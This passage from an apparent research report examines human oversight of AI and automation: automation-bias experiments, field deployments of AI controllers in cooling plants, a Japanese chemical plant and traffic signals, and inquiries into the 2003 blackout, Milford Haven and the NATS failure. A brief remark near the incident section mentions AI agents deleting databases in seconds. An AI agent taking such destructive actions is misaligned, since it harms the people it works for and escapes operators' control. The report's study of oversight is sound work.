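On these difficult patterns, AI advice with a warning would reduce total errors only if the AI were wrong less than about 22 per cent of the time. The warning may have had more effect in the second phase, when error rates on the pattern the AI had got wrong were 15 per cent for people given advice with a warning, 24 per cent for those given advice without one, and 6 per cent for people who had never had AI advice. Warned participants seem to have been less likely to learn the AI's mistake, although at first they had followed it almost as often as unwarned participants.

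Professional knowledge doesn't remove the problem. *AISIM* tested an AI tool with radiologists and general practitioners. In cases where all three of the tool's top suggestions were wrong, doctors had about 3.8 times the odds of giving one of those diagnoses when they could see the suggestions. If a doctor would reach one of those wrong diagnoses unaided in 10 per cent of cases, the figure with the tool would be about 30 per cent, with statistical uncertainty from 15 to 49 per cent. The study found no clear difference between more and less experienced doctors, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule one out.

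Approving an AI agent's actions is arguably harder than approving a diagnosis, because each request depends on the agent's earlier steps. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue in their position paper but do not measure it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who supervised a coding agent missed defects because their tests didn't produce the right evidence. More friction, such as an extra confirmation button, would not have provided that evidence, but a test written by someone who hadn't seen the agent's code might have.

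### What it is like to check an AI's work

An overseer also has to want to do the job well. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues studied this in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), through four workshops with 12 people who had experience of marking student work. The participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers that an AI had marked, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

Most participants began by re-marking every answer themselves, but they didn't have enough time and became frustrated. Some felt useless, bored or tired. They then suggested checking only some answers, such as those with full marks or none, unusual ones, and those of students who had narrowly failed. Some picked the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. One participant looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and had a better experience than the others. Another had concentrated on answers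 with full marks and felt bad about taking points away.

The participants wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for and where the AI was weak. They also wanted their work to make a difference and to have contact with colleagues. They sketched their own screens for checking the AI's answers. Some left out the "accept" button so that nobody would feel they had to go through the answers one at a time. Others sorted answers by the AI's confidence or added reminders to take a break. One group invented a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange answers, and another made the AI a dancing penguin. Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like AI may be pleasant to work with but could increase bias.

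The same problems could easily arise for a clerk who checks an AI's work orders. If the only rule is to "review the AI's output", the clerk has to decide which orders to open and how many. If the clerk chooses only strange or urgent ones, a fault that slightly delays ordinary repairs could go unnoticed for months. The clerk would catch more faults of this kind by checking a random sample, though the work may be duller. Sorting orders by the AI's confidence scores helps only if the scores are lower when the AI is wrong.

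The workshops recorded participants' experiences and ideas but did not measure how many errors they caught. More enjoyable work may keep overseers attentive, but it could also just make them feel better about missing errors. An employer who can afford only one remedy has better reason to choose training with deliberately inserted faults, because it improved detection in a controlled comparison. That training would have to include each kind of fault that matters.

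### An afternoon in a simulator and years in a control room

Experiments need frequent faults because researchers can't wait months for one. The aid in the spacecraft simulation failed on three of 14 faults. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, ChatGPT's final recommendation was wrong a third of the time. An aid that failed on one fault in 1,000 would be closer to what a plant would accept. At the pace of the spacecraft test, researchers would have to watch such an aid for about 119 hours, on average, to see one failure.

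Participants also quickly learn to watch for faults. Among students who had only been warned, 80 per cent overlooked the first fault that the automation missed, but only 22 per cent overlooked the second. Each person can therefore be surprised only once, so a group of ten yields ten useful observations. Someone who has watched a pump controller work perfectly for three years may be even less prepared for a fault than those students were.

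Other differences could make real operators better than the experiments suggest. Real operators know their plant and can expect serious consequences if they ignore a problem, whereas nobody is hurt if a simulated reactor overheats. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* used simulated patients, so it could test whether clinicians would reject dangerous drug doses. It is hard to tell whether the experiments overstate or understate real operators' performance overall, and the answer may differ between workplaces.

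*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes an experiment on AI advice for power grids in a replica control room with 16 operator consoles. Because of COVID restrictions, the researchers tested experts one at a time instead of in teams. In a working control room, a colleague might point out that a recommendation looks odd, though the 2010 review found automation bias in teams as well.

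An experiment lasting an afternoon is also too short to measure the loss of skill that Bainbridge feared, because forgetting how to run a plant takes months or years. Endsley and Kiris could observe people losing track of a situation because that can happen within a session.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more experiments of the usual kind would solve these problems, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. This view may be too pessimistic about basic weaknesses, such as accepting a false diagnosis, which appear in tasks as different as life support and radiology. But their argument is a good reason not to assume that a figure like 80 per cent applies to a particular control room.

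The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, combines several sources of data because each has weaknesses. It uses controlled experiments with licensed operators at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, a database of licensed operators' training scenarios, and laboratory studies of novices. Training records are also a promising source of data on people supervising AI. An instructor could plant one wrong AI recommendation in an otherwise ordinary drill and, over several years, record how many crews notice it the first time.

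## Field reports from plants, buildings, power grids and traffic signals

A few operators and developers have described AI that adjusts real equipment every day, in enough detail to show who could stop it. Their accounts cover months or years, but hardly any include the number of times someone switched the AI off.

| Deployment | What the AI can change | Who watches | What takes over | Reported stops |
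|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Cooling settings | Data-centre operators | Conventional rules on site | No figure |
| Two commercial cooling plants | 12 settings, such as water temperature and number of pumps | Building-control supplier and AI developers | The existing rule-based controller | Some, but no figure |
| Distillation column in Japan | Two valves | Plant operators | Operators setting the valves by hand | None in the first 35 days |
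| San José bus priority | Requests to traffic signals | City signal staff and the vendor | Ordinary signal timing | No figure |

### Google's data centres

In 2016, Google's AI recommended cooling settings for its data centres, which operators checked and entered themselves. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators found this took too much effort and asked whether they could get similar savings without that effort. Partly for this reason, Google removed the human approval step, and by 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres.

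Every five minutes, the AI reads thousands of sensors and predicts how different actions would affect energy use. It discards actions it is unsure about and those outside limits set by the operators. The AI runs in the cloud, so the control system at the data centre checks each instruction again against its own limits. If the AI breaks a safety limit, or an operator leaves AI mode, the data centre switches back to its conventional control rules. Google also gave up some energy savings for safety by confining the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used.

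Gamble and Gao reported that the energy needed per unit of cooling was 12 per cent below its historical level when direct control began and about 30 per cent below it nine months later. They attributed the improvement to more training data. A comparison with a historical baseline can't separate the effect of more data from that of other changes, such as better equipment or maintenance. They didn't publish how often operators left AI mode, or why.

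### Two commercial cooling plants

A later trial shows the oversight much more clearly. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how AI ran the cooling plants of a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by rewarding good results, in this case low energy use. Trane Technologies, which supplied the building controls, took part in the trial.

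The AI had to obey 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on their results. It could always obey the first kind, such as a permitted range for a temperature setting, by never considering a forbidden action. The second kind, such as a maximum temperature for the water leaving the plant, required a forecast. Ten neural networks predicted the results of up to 100,000 possible actions, and the software rejected an action with an upper limit if

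average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions > limit

Suppose the limit is 45°F (about 7°C) and the ten networks' average prediction is 44.5°F. The software adds the standard deviation of the predictions to the average, so it allows the action if the standard deviation is 0.3°F (a total of 44.8°F) and rejects it if the standard deviation is 0.7°F (45.2°F). This makes the check stricter when the predictions vary more, but it gives no protection if all ten networks were trained on data from the same faulty sensor.

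Writing the constraints was harder than expected. Building managers could tell whether a situation was acceptable when they saw it, but had never needed to list every unacceptable one in advance. Some constraints conflicted and left the AI with no permitted action. Others prohibited things the conventional controller did routinely. The developers and Trane relaxed several constraints during the trial, so the AI's authority changed while people were supervising it. An auditor would need to know which constraints applied on which day.

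The conventional controller ran the plant by default, and the AI could take over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the conventional controller if the AI broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. Trane and the AI developers could also turn the AI off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. After a manual stop, Trane had to flip the switch again before the AI could resume.

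Luo and colleagues mention that some of these exits led them to find problems in the sensor data, but they don't say how many exits there were. That number would help anyone planning to staff a similar system.

Early versions of the model predicted energy use well even though they ignored the AI's actions, so an operator who looked only at the model's accuracy would have missed the problem. The conventional controller had rarely varied its settings, so the historical data contained little about what happened when they changed. The team discovered the problem by changing one setting at a time, such as the number of chillers running, and checking whether the prediction changed as an engineer would expect.

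The AI also learned to compensate for badly calibrated sensors. In one case, the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one in the main supply pipe, so the AI could set the chiller to 47°F and still meet a 45°F limit in the pipe. An operator might think the 47°F setting was a mistake. If a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would leave the water in the pipe 2°F over the limit until the AI adjusted. Maintenance staff who recalibrate a sensor therefore need to tell the people supervising the AI.

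The savings were 9 per cent at one site and 13 per cent at the other. These are smaller than Google's 30 per cent but come from a stronger comparison. The AI and the conventional controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months, and the researchers compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. They had also tuned the conventional controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat. The AI kept to the limits on results about as well as the conventional controller, which sometimes broke them too. It saved less in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment was already running near its maximum.

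Alternating days also meant the fallback took control dozens of times at each site. These were planned handovers with working equipment, so they don't prove the fallback would cope in an emergency, but they would have revealed whether it had stopped working altogether.

Little has been published since then. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes the evidence from commercial buildings as coming from two field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, because there is no public primary source, although Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to the one used there.

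### A distillation column in Japan

The longest-running case is at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, where ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. A distillation column separates the butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. Conventional controllers couldn't keep the liquid level steady while making good use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. The automation company Yokogawa supplied a reinforcement-learning controller to adjust the valves instead.

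Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article from a 2026 conference that Yokogawa sponsored, describes how the plant gave the AI control in stages. The AI first learned on a simulator built from plant data. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. After that, the AI moved the valves directly, within fixed limits and with the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (mechanisms that block an action unless certain conditions hold) still active. Operators could stop the AI at any time.

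The AI then controlled the valves for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reported that the plant's products met its standards and that "basically, no human intervention was required". The ENEOS manager quoted by Control Global was more definite, saying there had been no manual takeover.

The operators still had doubts. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalled several phone calls from operators asking whether it was all right to stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The calls could be a good sign, since the operators were paying attention and had someone to ask. But an operator who has to phone for permission may not stop a real fault in time.

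The test also gave people a reason to leave the AI running. According to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, the column had to run for at least 30 days entirely under AI control, so an operator who took over as a precaution on day 29 could have made the test fail. A fairer test of oversight would count a justified stop as a success.

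ENEOS installed a more stable version of the AI after a maintenance shutdown in April 2022, and Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption after almost a year of testing. By the 2026 conference, the AI had been in use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, and the manager reported no model-related problems. ENEOS reports using about 40 per cent less steam than under manual control. Staff are developing another version and say they can roll back to the current one if it fails.

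Returning to operation without AI is less simple. At Google, a conventional controller takes over, but at Yokkaichi the AI does a job that conventional controllers couldn't do. If it is stopped, operators have to set the valves by hand again. At four adjustments an hour, they would once have made about 35,000 a year. Yokogawa counts the end of round-the-clock manual control as a safety benefit because it reduces the burden on operators and prevents errors. That may be true while the AI works, but operators lose the practice that Bainbridge thought they needed for taking over. None of these accounts mentions regular manual practice.

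### Electricity control rooms

Moving an AI from advice to direct control would be riskier in an electricity control room than in a building's cooling plant. Buildings warm up slowly, so operators usually have some minutes to return a cooling plant to its old rules. When a power line fails, its load shifts to other lines at once and can overload them.

The supervisory uses on CISA's list and the AI in the experiment with power-grid experts were all advisory. This suggests that most control-room AI is advisory but doesn't establish it, because neither source includes a count of what grid operators have installed. Some grid functions, such as balancing within milliseconds, have to be automatic.

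Google's experience suggests that an advisory system may not stay advisory. If grid operators receive recommendations every few minutes and nearly all are good, they may also ask for software that applies them automatically. Before agreeing, a grid company would need to know how many recommendations its operators rejected and how many of those rejections prevented a problem.

### Bus priority in San José

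San José uses AI to reduce the time buses wait at red lights. Software from LYT uses a bus's location to predict when it will reach the next junction. According to the City of San José's *Centralized Transit Signal Priority*, the system can extend a green light, shorten a red one or change the order of the lights. The city was adding it at 671 signals, and all bus routes have used it since 31 October 2025. In an earlier pilot, the city authorised priority at only 17 of the 42 signals on one route (LYT, 2023).

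LYT's cloud-based AI sends requests to the signal controller, a conventional computer at the junction that switches the lights. The controller enforces minimum green times, yellow lights, pauses in which every direction has a red light, and enough time for pedestrians to finish crossing. Suppose a bus is ten seconds away when people start to cross a 20-metre road in front of it. At 1.1 metres a second they need about 18 seconds, and the change of lights takes another five. The bus will wait about 13 seconds, because the AI's request can't shorten either step.

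US signal cabinets normally also contain a conflict monitor, a separate device that checks the power going to the lamps. If two conflicting directions get a green light at the same time, it overrides the controller and switches the junction to flashing lights. This works whether the cause is the AI, the controller or a damaged cable. But the monitor can't detect bad timing. If the AI predicts every bus 20 seconds too early, the lights may repeatedly hold up a side street needlessly without showing a dangerous combination.

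Someone therefore has to notice such errors another way. According to an AI review by the City of San José, the transport department has LYT manage the system overall, while city staff monitor communications with the signals and manage their timing. Staff tested the predictions by riding buses and comparing predicted arrival times with real ones. If the system fails, they can turn priority off, and buses will wait at signals as they did before.

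The fallback is simple, but faults are hard to detect. The department wrote that staff and residents would have to infer a problem from a bus waiting a long time or a junction with flashing lights. A driver on a side street who waits an extra 15 seconds is unlikely to suspect a faulty bus prediction. The city expected a software update in 2023 to show bus travel times in real time. That would help, but the city would also need to measure delays on side streets.

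The reported gains vary widely. The Office of Mayor Matt Mahan's *City of San José Announces 20% Faster Bus Trips Citywide Using AI* (2026) reports a 20 per cent increase in bus speed but gives no method or comparison period. It also reports that an earlier pilot on two routes halved the time buses spent at red lights. A 20 per cent increase in speed shortens a journey by about 17 per cent. For halved red-light waits alone to produce that saving citywide, buses would previously have had to spend about a third of their journey time at red lights.

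Other evaluations found smaller effects. OCTA's *Harbor Boulevard Pilot Innovative Transit Signal Priority Study* (2025) tested LYT's system at nine junctions in Fullerton, California. The delay at each signal fell by more than 30 per cent, but journey times fell by only 7 to 8 per cent, because buses also spend time moving and picking up passengers. The transport authority reported no signal failures caused by the system.

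VTA's *Trips Reliability Improvement and Performance System (TRIPS) Final Implementation Report* (2025) covers a route through San José and Santa Clara, which use different vendors. Total running times stayed about the same, and northbound journeys became slightly longer, mainly because buses spent more time at busy stops. VTA, the bus operator, had hoped for a 5 to 10 per cent improvement in travel time, yet concluded that the trial had generally met its goals. The data covered a short period and didn't separate out the effects of roadworks or weather. These results don't disprove the citywide figure, but they are a good reason to publish the method behind it.

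### When AI gets more control of a junction

At a busy pedestrian crossing in Manly, Sydney, the AI has less authority than in San José. It counts the people waiting from thermal camera images, and SCATS, the state's conventional traffic-control system, extends the pedestrian green according to four fixed thresholds. A miscount can lengthen the green only as far as those rules allow. NSW Government's *Wait less, walk safer* reports a 34 per cent fall in people stepping out on a flashing red signal. This is encouraging, but the trial measured risky behaviour, not injuries.

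AI has more control in Beijing, where a system at 19 junctions can add 1 to 15 seconds to a green light, according to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026). At 13 of the junctions, average speeds rose by about 21 per cent. The newspaper contrasts the AI with fixed-time signals, which are easier to outperform than a conventional system that already adapts to traffic, such as SCATS.

In another district, separate AI agents diagnose congestion, write new timing plans, apply them and evaluate the results. Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) reports that the agents cover 62 junctions and inspect them every 15 to 20 minutes. Staff used to go through reports junction by junction, and police adjusted signals by hand at rush hour when necessary. The headline figure of half as many stops on one main road applies outside peak hours. The more general figure is a 25.2 per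 cent reduction in stops on main roads after the agents coordinated the green lights. The article doesn't describe any limits on the agents' plans or any procedure for stopping them. Both may exist, but an outsider can't judge the oversight without knowing what they are. Having one agent evaluate the other agents' plans is no substitute for an independent check.

A trial in Petrie, Queensland, goes further by replacing the signal controller. According to City of Moreton Bay's *Green light for Australia-first pilot of AI-powered traffic signalling* (2026), the new hardware will manage each traffic movement separately instead of following a fixed sequence. The council announced the trial in July and planned to install the equipment later in 2026. iTnews' *City of Moreton Bay to trial object detection and AI* adds that four cameras and two laser scanners will monitor the junction, and the existing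 detectors in the road will stay in use. The first junction will run for 12 months, and the whole pilot should end in early 2029. Information Age's *AI powered traffic lights to free up congested roads* reports the supplier's claim that its technology can cut waiting times by more than 10 per cent.

The council also plans to shorten the time when all directions have a red light, while keeping what it calls safe margins. That pause protects people from a driver who enters late. At 60 kilometres an hour a car travels about 17 metres in a second, so cutting even one second makes it more important that the sensors detect the late car. Failing to detect a car in Petrie could contribute to a collision unless a separate safeguard catches the error, whereas failing to detect a bus in San José delays its passengers. The council is sensibly starting with one junction, but its announcement doesn't explain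 what takes over if the new controller fails.

### How far the successes can be generalised

A longer record without problems is stronger evidence of reliability. The formula for audits without errors gives rough upper limits. After 35 days without a takeover at Yokkaichi, the true rate could still have been as high as one every 12 days. After four years without a problem, the limit falls to about one every 16 months. These estimates assume that conditions stayed similar and that the plant would have recorded and reported every problem. The term "model-related" may also exclude sensor or network failures, which would matter just as much to the operator on duty.

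No similar calculation is possible for AI control in general. Companies have little reason to publicize AI that failed, so the published cases are probably better than average. Their savings can't be ranked either, because Google used a historical baseline, ENEOS compared the AI with manual control, and San José didn't publish its comparison. The alternating-day comparison by Luo and colleagues gives the most trustworthy estimate of the AI's own contribution.

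The cases show that AI can run real equipment for long periods under certain conditions. In the cooling plants and at Yokkaichi, the processes were fairly slow, the AI controlled a limited set of settings within limits it couldn't change, and the equipment could still be run without it. Because these conditions occurred together, it is hard to tell which mattered most, and the cases are weak support for giving an AI control of a whole refinery or removing the conventional controller. Polymerisation, which ENEOS staff hope to try the AI on next and expect to be difficult, would be a more demanding test.

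Operators could get better evidence without a research project by logging every stop, its cause and whether it proved necessary, and by scheduling regular days without the AI. One such day a month would reduce the savings by roughly 3 per cent. At Yokkaichi, it would also give the operators on shift nearly a hundred chances to practise setting the valves.

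## Official investigations of automation failures in control rooms

Companies rarely publish what happened when someone had to stop their AI, but government investigators have reconstructed some failures of older automation almost minute by minute. Three well-documented cases involve a power grid, a refinery and an air traffic service. All three systems followed rules written by engineers and none used machine learning, so the cases are direct evidence of how people oversee automation but only indirect evidence about AI.

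### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio spread across eight US states and into Canada. About 50 million people lost power, according to *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* (Shepard, 2003). In its final report, published in April 2004, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force traced the start of the blackout to FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron.

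Three of the high-voltage lines serving that area touched trees that had grown too tall, and each line switched off automatically. None was carrying more than its emergency rating. Just before the first line failed, the grid could have survived any one of more than 800 failures, including the loss of that line. Once it failed, the operators needed to adjust the grid within 30 minutes so that it could survive the next failure, but they didn't know that anything had happened.

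| Time | On the grid and in the computers | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls | Alarms stop arriving, with no warning that the software has failed |
| 14:27 | A line shared with a neighbouring utility switches off and reconnects | The neighbour phones, but an operator dismisses the report as wrong or irrelevant |
| 14:41 to 14:54 | The main alarm server fails, the stalled software moves to the backup, and the backup fails too | Automatic messages alert the IT staff, who don't tell the operators |
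| 15:05 | The first line fails | No alarm |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server | The alarms are still frozen, but the IT staff don't check with the operators |
| 15:32 | The second line fails | No alarm; the regional coordinator phones at 15:36 about an overload |
| 15:41 | The third line fails | An operator tells the IT staff about the alarm problem a minute later |
| 16:06 | Another major line fails and the blackout spreads out of control | |

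The computer system generally kept collecting correct measurements, so it still held most of the information the operators needed. They could have found the failed lines by searching through many separate screens, but they had no reason to search while they believed the alarms were working. Other clues were screens that normally refreshed within three seconds but sometimes took up to 59, and pens that drew flat lines on several paper charts. The Task Force found no sign that anyone had reported the charts.

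The regional coordinator, MISO, should have provided a second check. At about midday, a MISO analyst turned off the automatic runs of a program that estimates the state of the grid to fix a data problem. The analyst fixed it but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on before going to lunch. Colleagues noticed at about 14:40, but a second data problem kept the program from working properly until 16:04, two minutes before the blackout began to spread. The two organisations lost their main warning tools on the same afternoon for unrelated reasons.

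The operators had 51 minutes between the last alarm and the first line failure, and another 36 before the third. They had the authority to cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid, though they rarely had reason to use it. The Task Force modelled cuts of 500 and 1,000 megawatts made before 15:41, and concluded that a cut on this scale would have prevented the line failure that set off the wider blackout. By 15:46, when the operators were beginning to understand the problem, they would have had to cut at least 1,500 megawatts, more than a fifth of the area's demand, and even that might have been too late.

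The investigators of the 2003 blackout made 46 recommendations. The first was to replace voluntary reliability guidelines with mandatory rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004) reports that they also called for better training and certification of grid operators.

### The explosion at Milford Haven

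On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and about five hours later an explosion injured 26 people. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, lists among the main failings a control valve that was shut although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel it couldn't leave, and eventually about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped through a broken pipe.

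The operators could see many separate readings and alarms, but their screens gave no overview of the process. Comparing the flows in and out could have exposed the shut valve. If 50 cubic metres an hour enter a vessel and 10 leave, the vessel is filling up, whatever the valve's indicator shows. The investigators recommended displays that include this kind of comparison, fewer alarms, safety-critical alarms that are easy to distinguish from the rest, and training in when to shut a plant down. The operators had hours to stop the unit, but people kept trying to run it when they should have shut it down.

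In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Two later documents, EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, and the American standard ISA-18.2, set out what an operator can reasonably handle. The EEMUA rates below come from a paper by the automation supplier ABB. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics* uses both EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2 to define an alarm flood.

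| Situation | Alarms in ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Normal running, long-term average (EEMUA 191) | Fewer than 1 |
| First ten minutes after a major upset (EEMUA 191) | Fewer than 10 |
| Alarm flood (ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191) | Starts above 10, ends below 5 |
| Milford Haven, shortly before the explosion | About 250 |

The alarm rate at Milford Haven was about 25 times the level at which an alarm flood begins. The refinery didn't break these limits, because they came later, with the first editions of EEMUA 191 in 1999 and ISA-18.2 in 2009. EEMUA still revises its guidance, and the fourth edition of *Alarm Systems* appeared in 2024.

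Even ten alarms in ten minutes can be too many. They would take 70 minutes to handle at the seven minutes per alarm assumed for the pumping station. The limit is realistic only if most alarms need little thought or have the same cause.

Averages can also hide an alarm flood. Emerson's *Alarm Management by Numbers* gives a typical target of less than 1 per cent of the time in flood, which allows about seven hours a month. A plant could have 11 minutes like those at Milford Haven and easily meet that target, although it would fail Emerson's separate limit of ten alarms in any ten minutes. *EEMUA 191 Implications of Revision 3 on KPIs* describes a measure that averages the alarm counts from each day's worst ten minutes over a month. If that count is 250 on one day and five on each of the other 29, the average is only about 13. Managers therefore also need to check the month's worst single period.

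None of these limits would have helped in Ohio, where the alarms stopped entirely. Operators also need a way to tell normal conditions from a broken alarm system, such as a test signal every minute and a separate device that sounds if the signal doesn't arrive.

### The UK air traffic failure of 2023

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, a single flight plan stopped both the main and backup computers that processed flight plans for NATS, the UK's main air traffic service. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others and cost between £75 million and £100 million.

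The flight was from Los Angeles to Paris, and its plan was valid. The software searched for a waypoint to mark where the aircraft would leave UK airspace and chose DVL, the code for Deauville in France. But the DVL in the airline's original plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code. The aircraft therefore appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering it. The main computer treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself so that it wouldn't send bad data to air traffic controllers. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and also disconnected itself. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

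Engineers could see at once that the system had stopped, but not which plan was responsible. The plan stayed at the front of the queue, so each time they reconnected the system, the computer that stored incoming messages sent the plan again and the processor stopped again. The message computer had no function for removing a plan that kept failing.

NATS had four hours of flight data in storage. Staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, while the computer could process about 800 an hour in a busy period. NATS therefore limited the number of flights from 11:00, two and a half hours after the failure. The panel found no safety incidents that resulted directly from the failure.

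The engineer on site had a basic knowledge of 50 to 60 systems and tried a restart after 27 minutes. A specialist on call at home tried to fix the problem remotely. When that didn't work, the specialist travelled in and arrived more than three hours after the failure. Another restart also failed. The design expert wasn't on call and joined after 3 hours 21 minutes. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, joined after just over four hours and, by its own estimate, found the solution within 30 minutes. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, nearly six hours after the failure, and the last flight limits ended at 18:03.

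NATS calculated that keeping specialists on site at all times would require 102 more engineers and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The extra staff would justify that cost only if they prevented a failure of this size every four to nine years. The panel instead recommended matching on-site expertise to demand, for example with more cover in summer.

An earlier phone call might have achieved more at much lower cost. The repair took 1 hour 48 minutes from the first recorded call with the manufacturer. If NATS had called after the first failed restart at 08:59 and the repair had taken equally long, the system would have been working by 10:47, before the flight limits began. This estimate is optimistic because the engineers had already ruled out several causes before the actual call. But it suggests that the decision to escalate should depend on how much time is left, rather than on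 whether each level of support has run out of ideas.

The system had processed more than 15 million plans without meeting this combination of circumstances. By the formula for audits without errors, that record rules out only a failure rate above about one in 5 million plans. If the plans were spread evenly over the five years since the software's introduction in 2018, the system could still fail every 20 months. The record also covered two versions of the software. Tests in 2024 showed that the 2018 version would have sent the problem plan to staff and continued working. It contained a check that NATS hadn't known about and that the manufacturer left out when it rewrote the software in 2021.

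The panel made 34 recommendations. It asked NATS to review its fallback arrangements, software testing and policy on using different software in backups. It also wanted the whole industry to rehearse major incidents regularly. The panel concluded that the system should have been able to set aside the data that stopped it.

### Who gets the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the tendency to blame the nearest human operator for a failure they had little power to prevent. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

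These investigations mostly don't fit that pattern. The Task Force did fault an operator in Ohio who dismissed the neighbouring utility's report without checking it, and IT staff who restarted a server without asking whether the alarms were working again. It also found that the operators lacked adequate emergency training, but it held FirstEnergy responsible for that, for the overgrown trees and for failing to study the weaknesses of its own grid. The alarm software had failed before, and the company had given operators no way to detect another failure.

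In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, the North American grid reliability body, looked for causes in the decisions and failures to act of individuals, groups and organisations, so it refused to count "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. It assigned responsibility for the trees to those in charge of the trimming programme, though this approach could easily push blame towards whoever was on duty.

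The Milford Haven findings are similar. The regulator linked the human mistake, trying to keep the unit running, to emergency procedures and training. It listed the mistake with poor maintenance, poor displays and a plant change that nobody had properly assessed. In the NATS case, the manufacturer told the panel that it would have been unreasonable to expect the engineers to find the fault alone.

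News coverage was less careful. Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) listed "operator error" first among the blackout's causes. Newswav's *Engineer's password problem contributed to air traffic control failure* (2024) led with the password problem, which was only one of eight reasons the repair was slow. Even that problem arose because the system's architecture made the engineer's login hard to verify.

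Elish's idea therefore fits some of the headlines better than it fits the official findings. But these were large public inquiries with the time and expertise to look beyond the control room. A company's internal review of a flooded street may have neither, and its managers may prefer to blame the operator. The reports also don't show whether employers disciplined anyone. When investigators assess an individual, they can reasonably ask whether that person had the information, time, training and authority to act. The operators in Ohio had the authority and some of the information, so they bear a small part of the responsibility.

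### What carries over to learned systems

Several of these problems don't depend on how the software makes decisions. A drift detector can stall without warning, as FirstEnergy's alarms did, and operators would probably take the lack of warnings as a sign that the model was accurate. A backup that runs the same learned model is likely to repeat its mistakes. A queue can send an AI controller the same harmful message after every restart. Retraining can remove a useful behaviour that nobody knew the model had, much as the 2021 rewrite removed the unknown check.

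The shortage of experts may be worse with AI. The manufacturer of the flight-planning software could trace the fault to one message and a missing piece of logic. An AI vendor's engineers may not be able to explain a neural network's decision as precisely, even if they respond immediately.

The largest difference is that a learned model can be wrong even when every component is working. In Ohio a program had stalled, and at Milford Haven a valve was in the wrong position, so an investigator could compare each with what it should have been doing. A model may underestimate the inflow to a sewer while its sensors and software work properly and no error message appears, and restarting it does not remove the weakness.

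The flight-planning software was also faulty, because the manufacturer had left out the logic for handling duplicate waypoint codes. But it detected an impossible result and stopped. A learned model might instead choose the wrong exit point and carry on. This could be better for passengers, since one bad plan would no longer stop all the others, but it could also be more dangerous, because controllers might receive a plausible but wrong route, which the designers had tried to prevent. Engineers can keep the old protection by having a conventional program check that every aircraft enters UK airspace before it leaves. That check wouldn't catch a wrong route that was still possible, so staff would also need to compare predicted routes with where aircraft fly.

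## Incident reports from company software and AI agents

The failures in Ohio and at Milford Haven took hours to develop, but faulty company software can do most of its damage in minutes, and an AI agent can delete a database in seconds. Governments rarely investigate such cases as thoroughly as a blackout. Most information about them comes from regulators' orders, companies' own accounts of what went wrong and news reports.

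### Knight Capital's rollback

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital made unintended trades for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight sent customers' orders to the market through a program on eight servers. In the days before the failure, a technician installed new code but missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A marker in certain orders was supposed to switch on the new code, but the same marker had once switched on the old code. When marked orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran the old code. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that signaled to the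 old code that an order was complete, and had not tested the code again. The server therefore kept buying and selling after orders were complete, and 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

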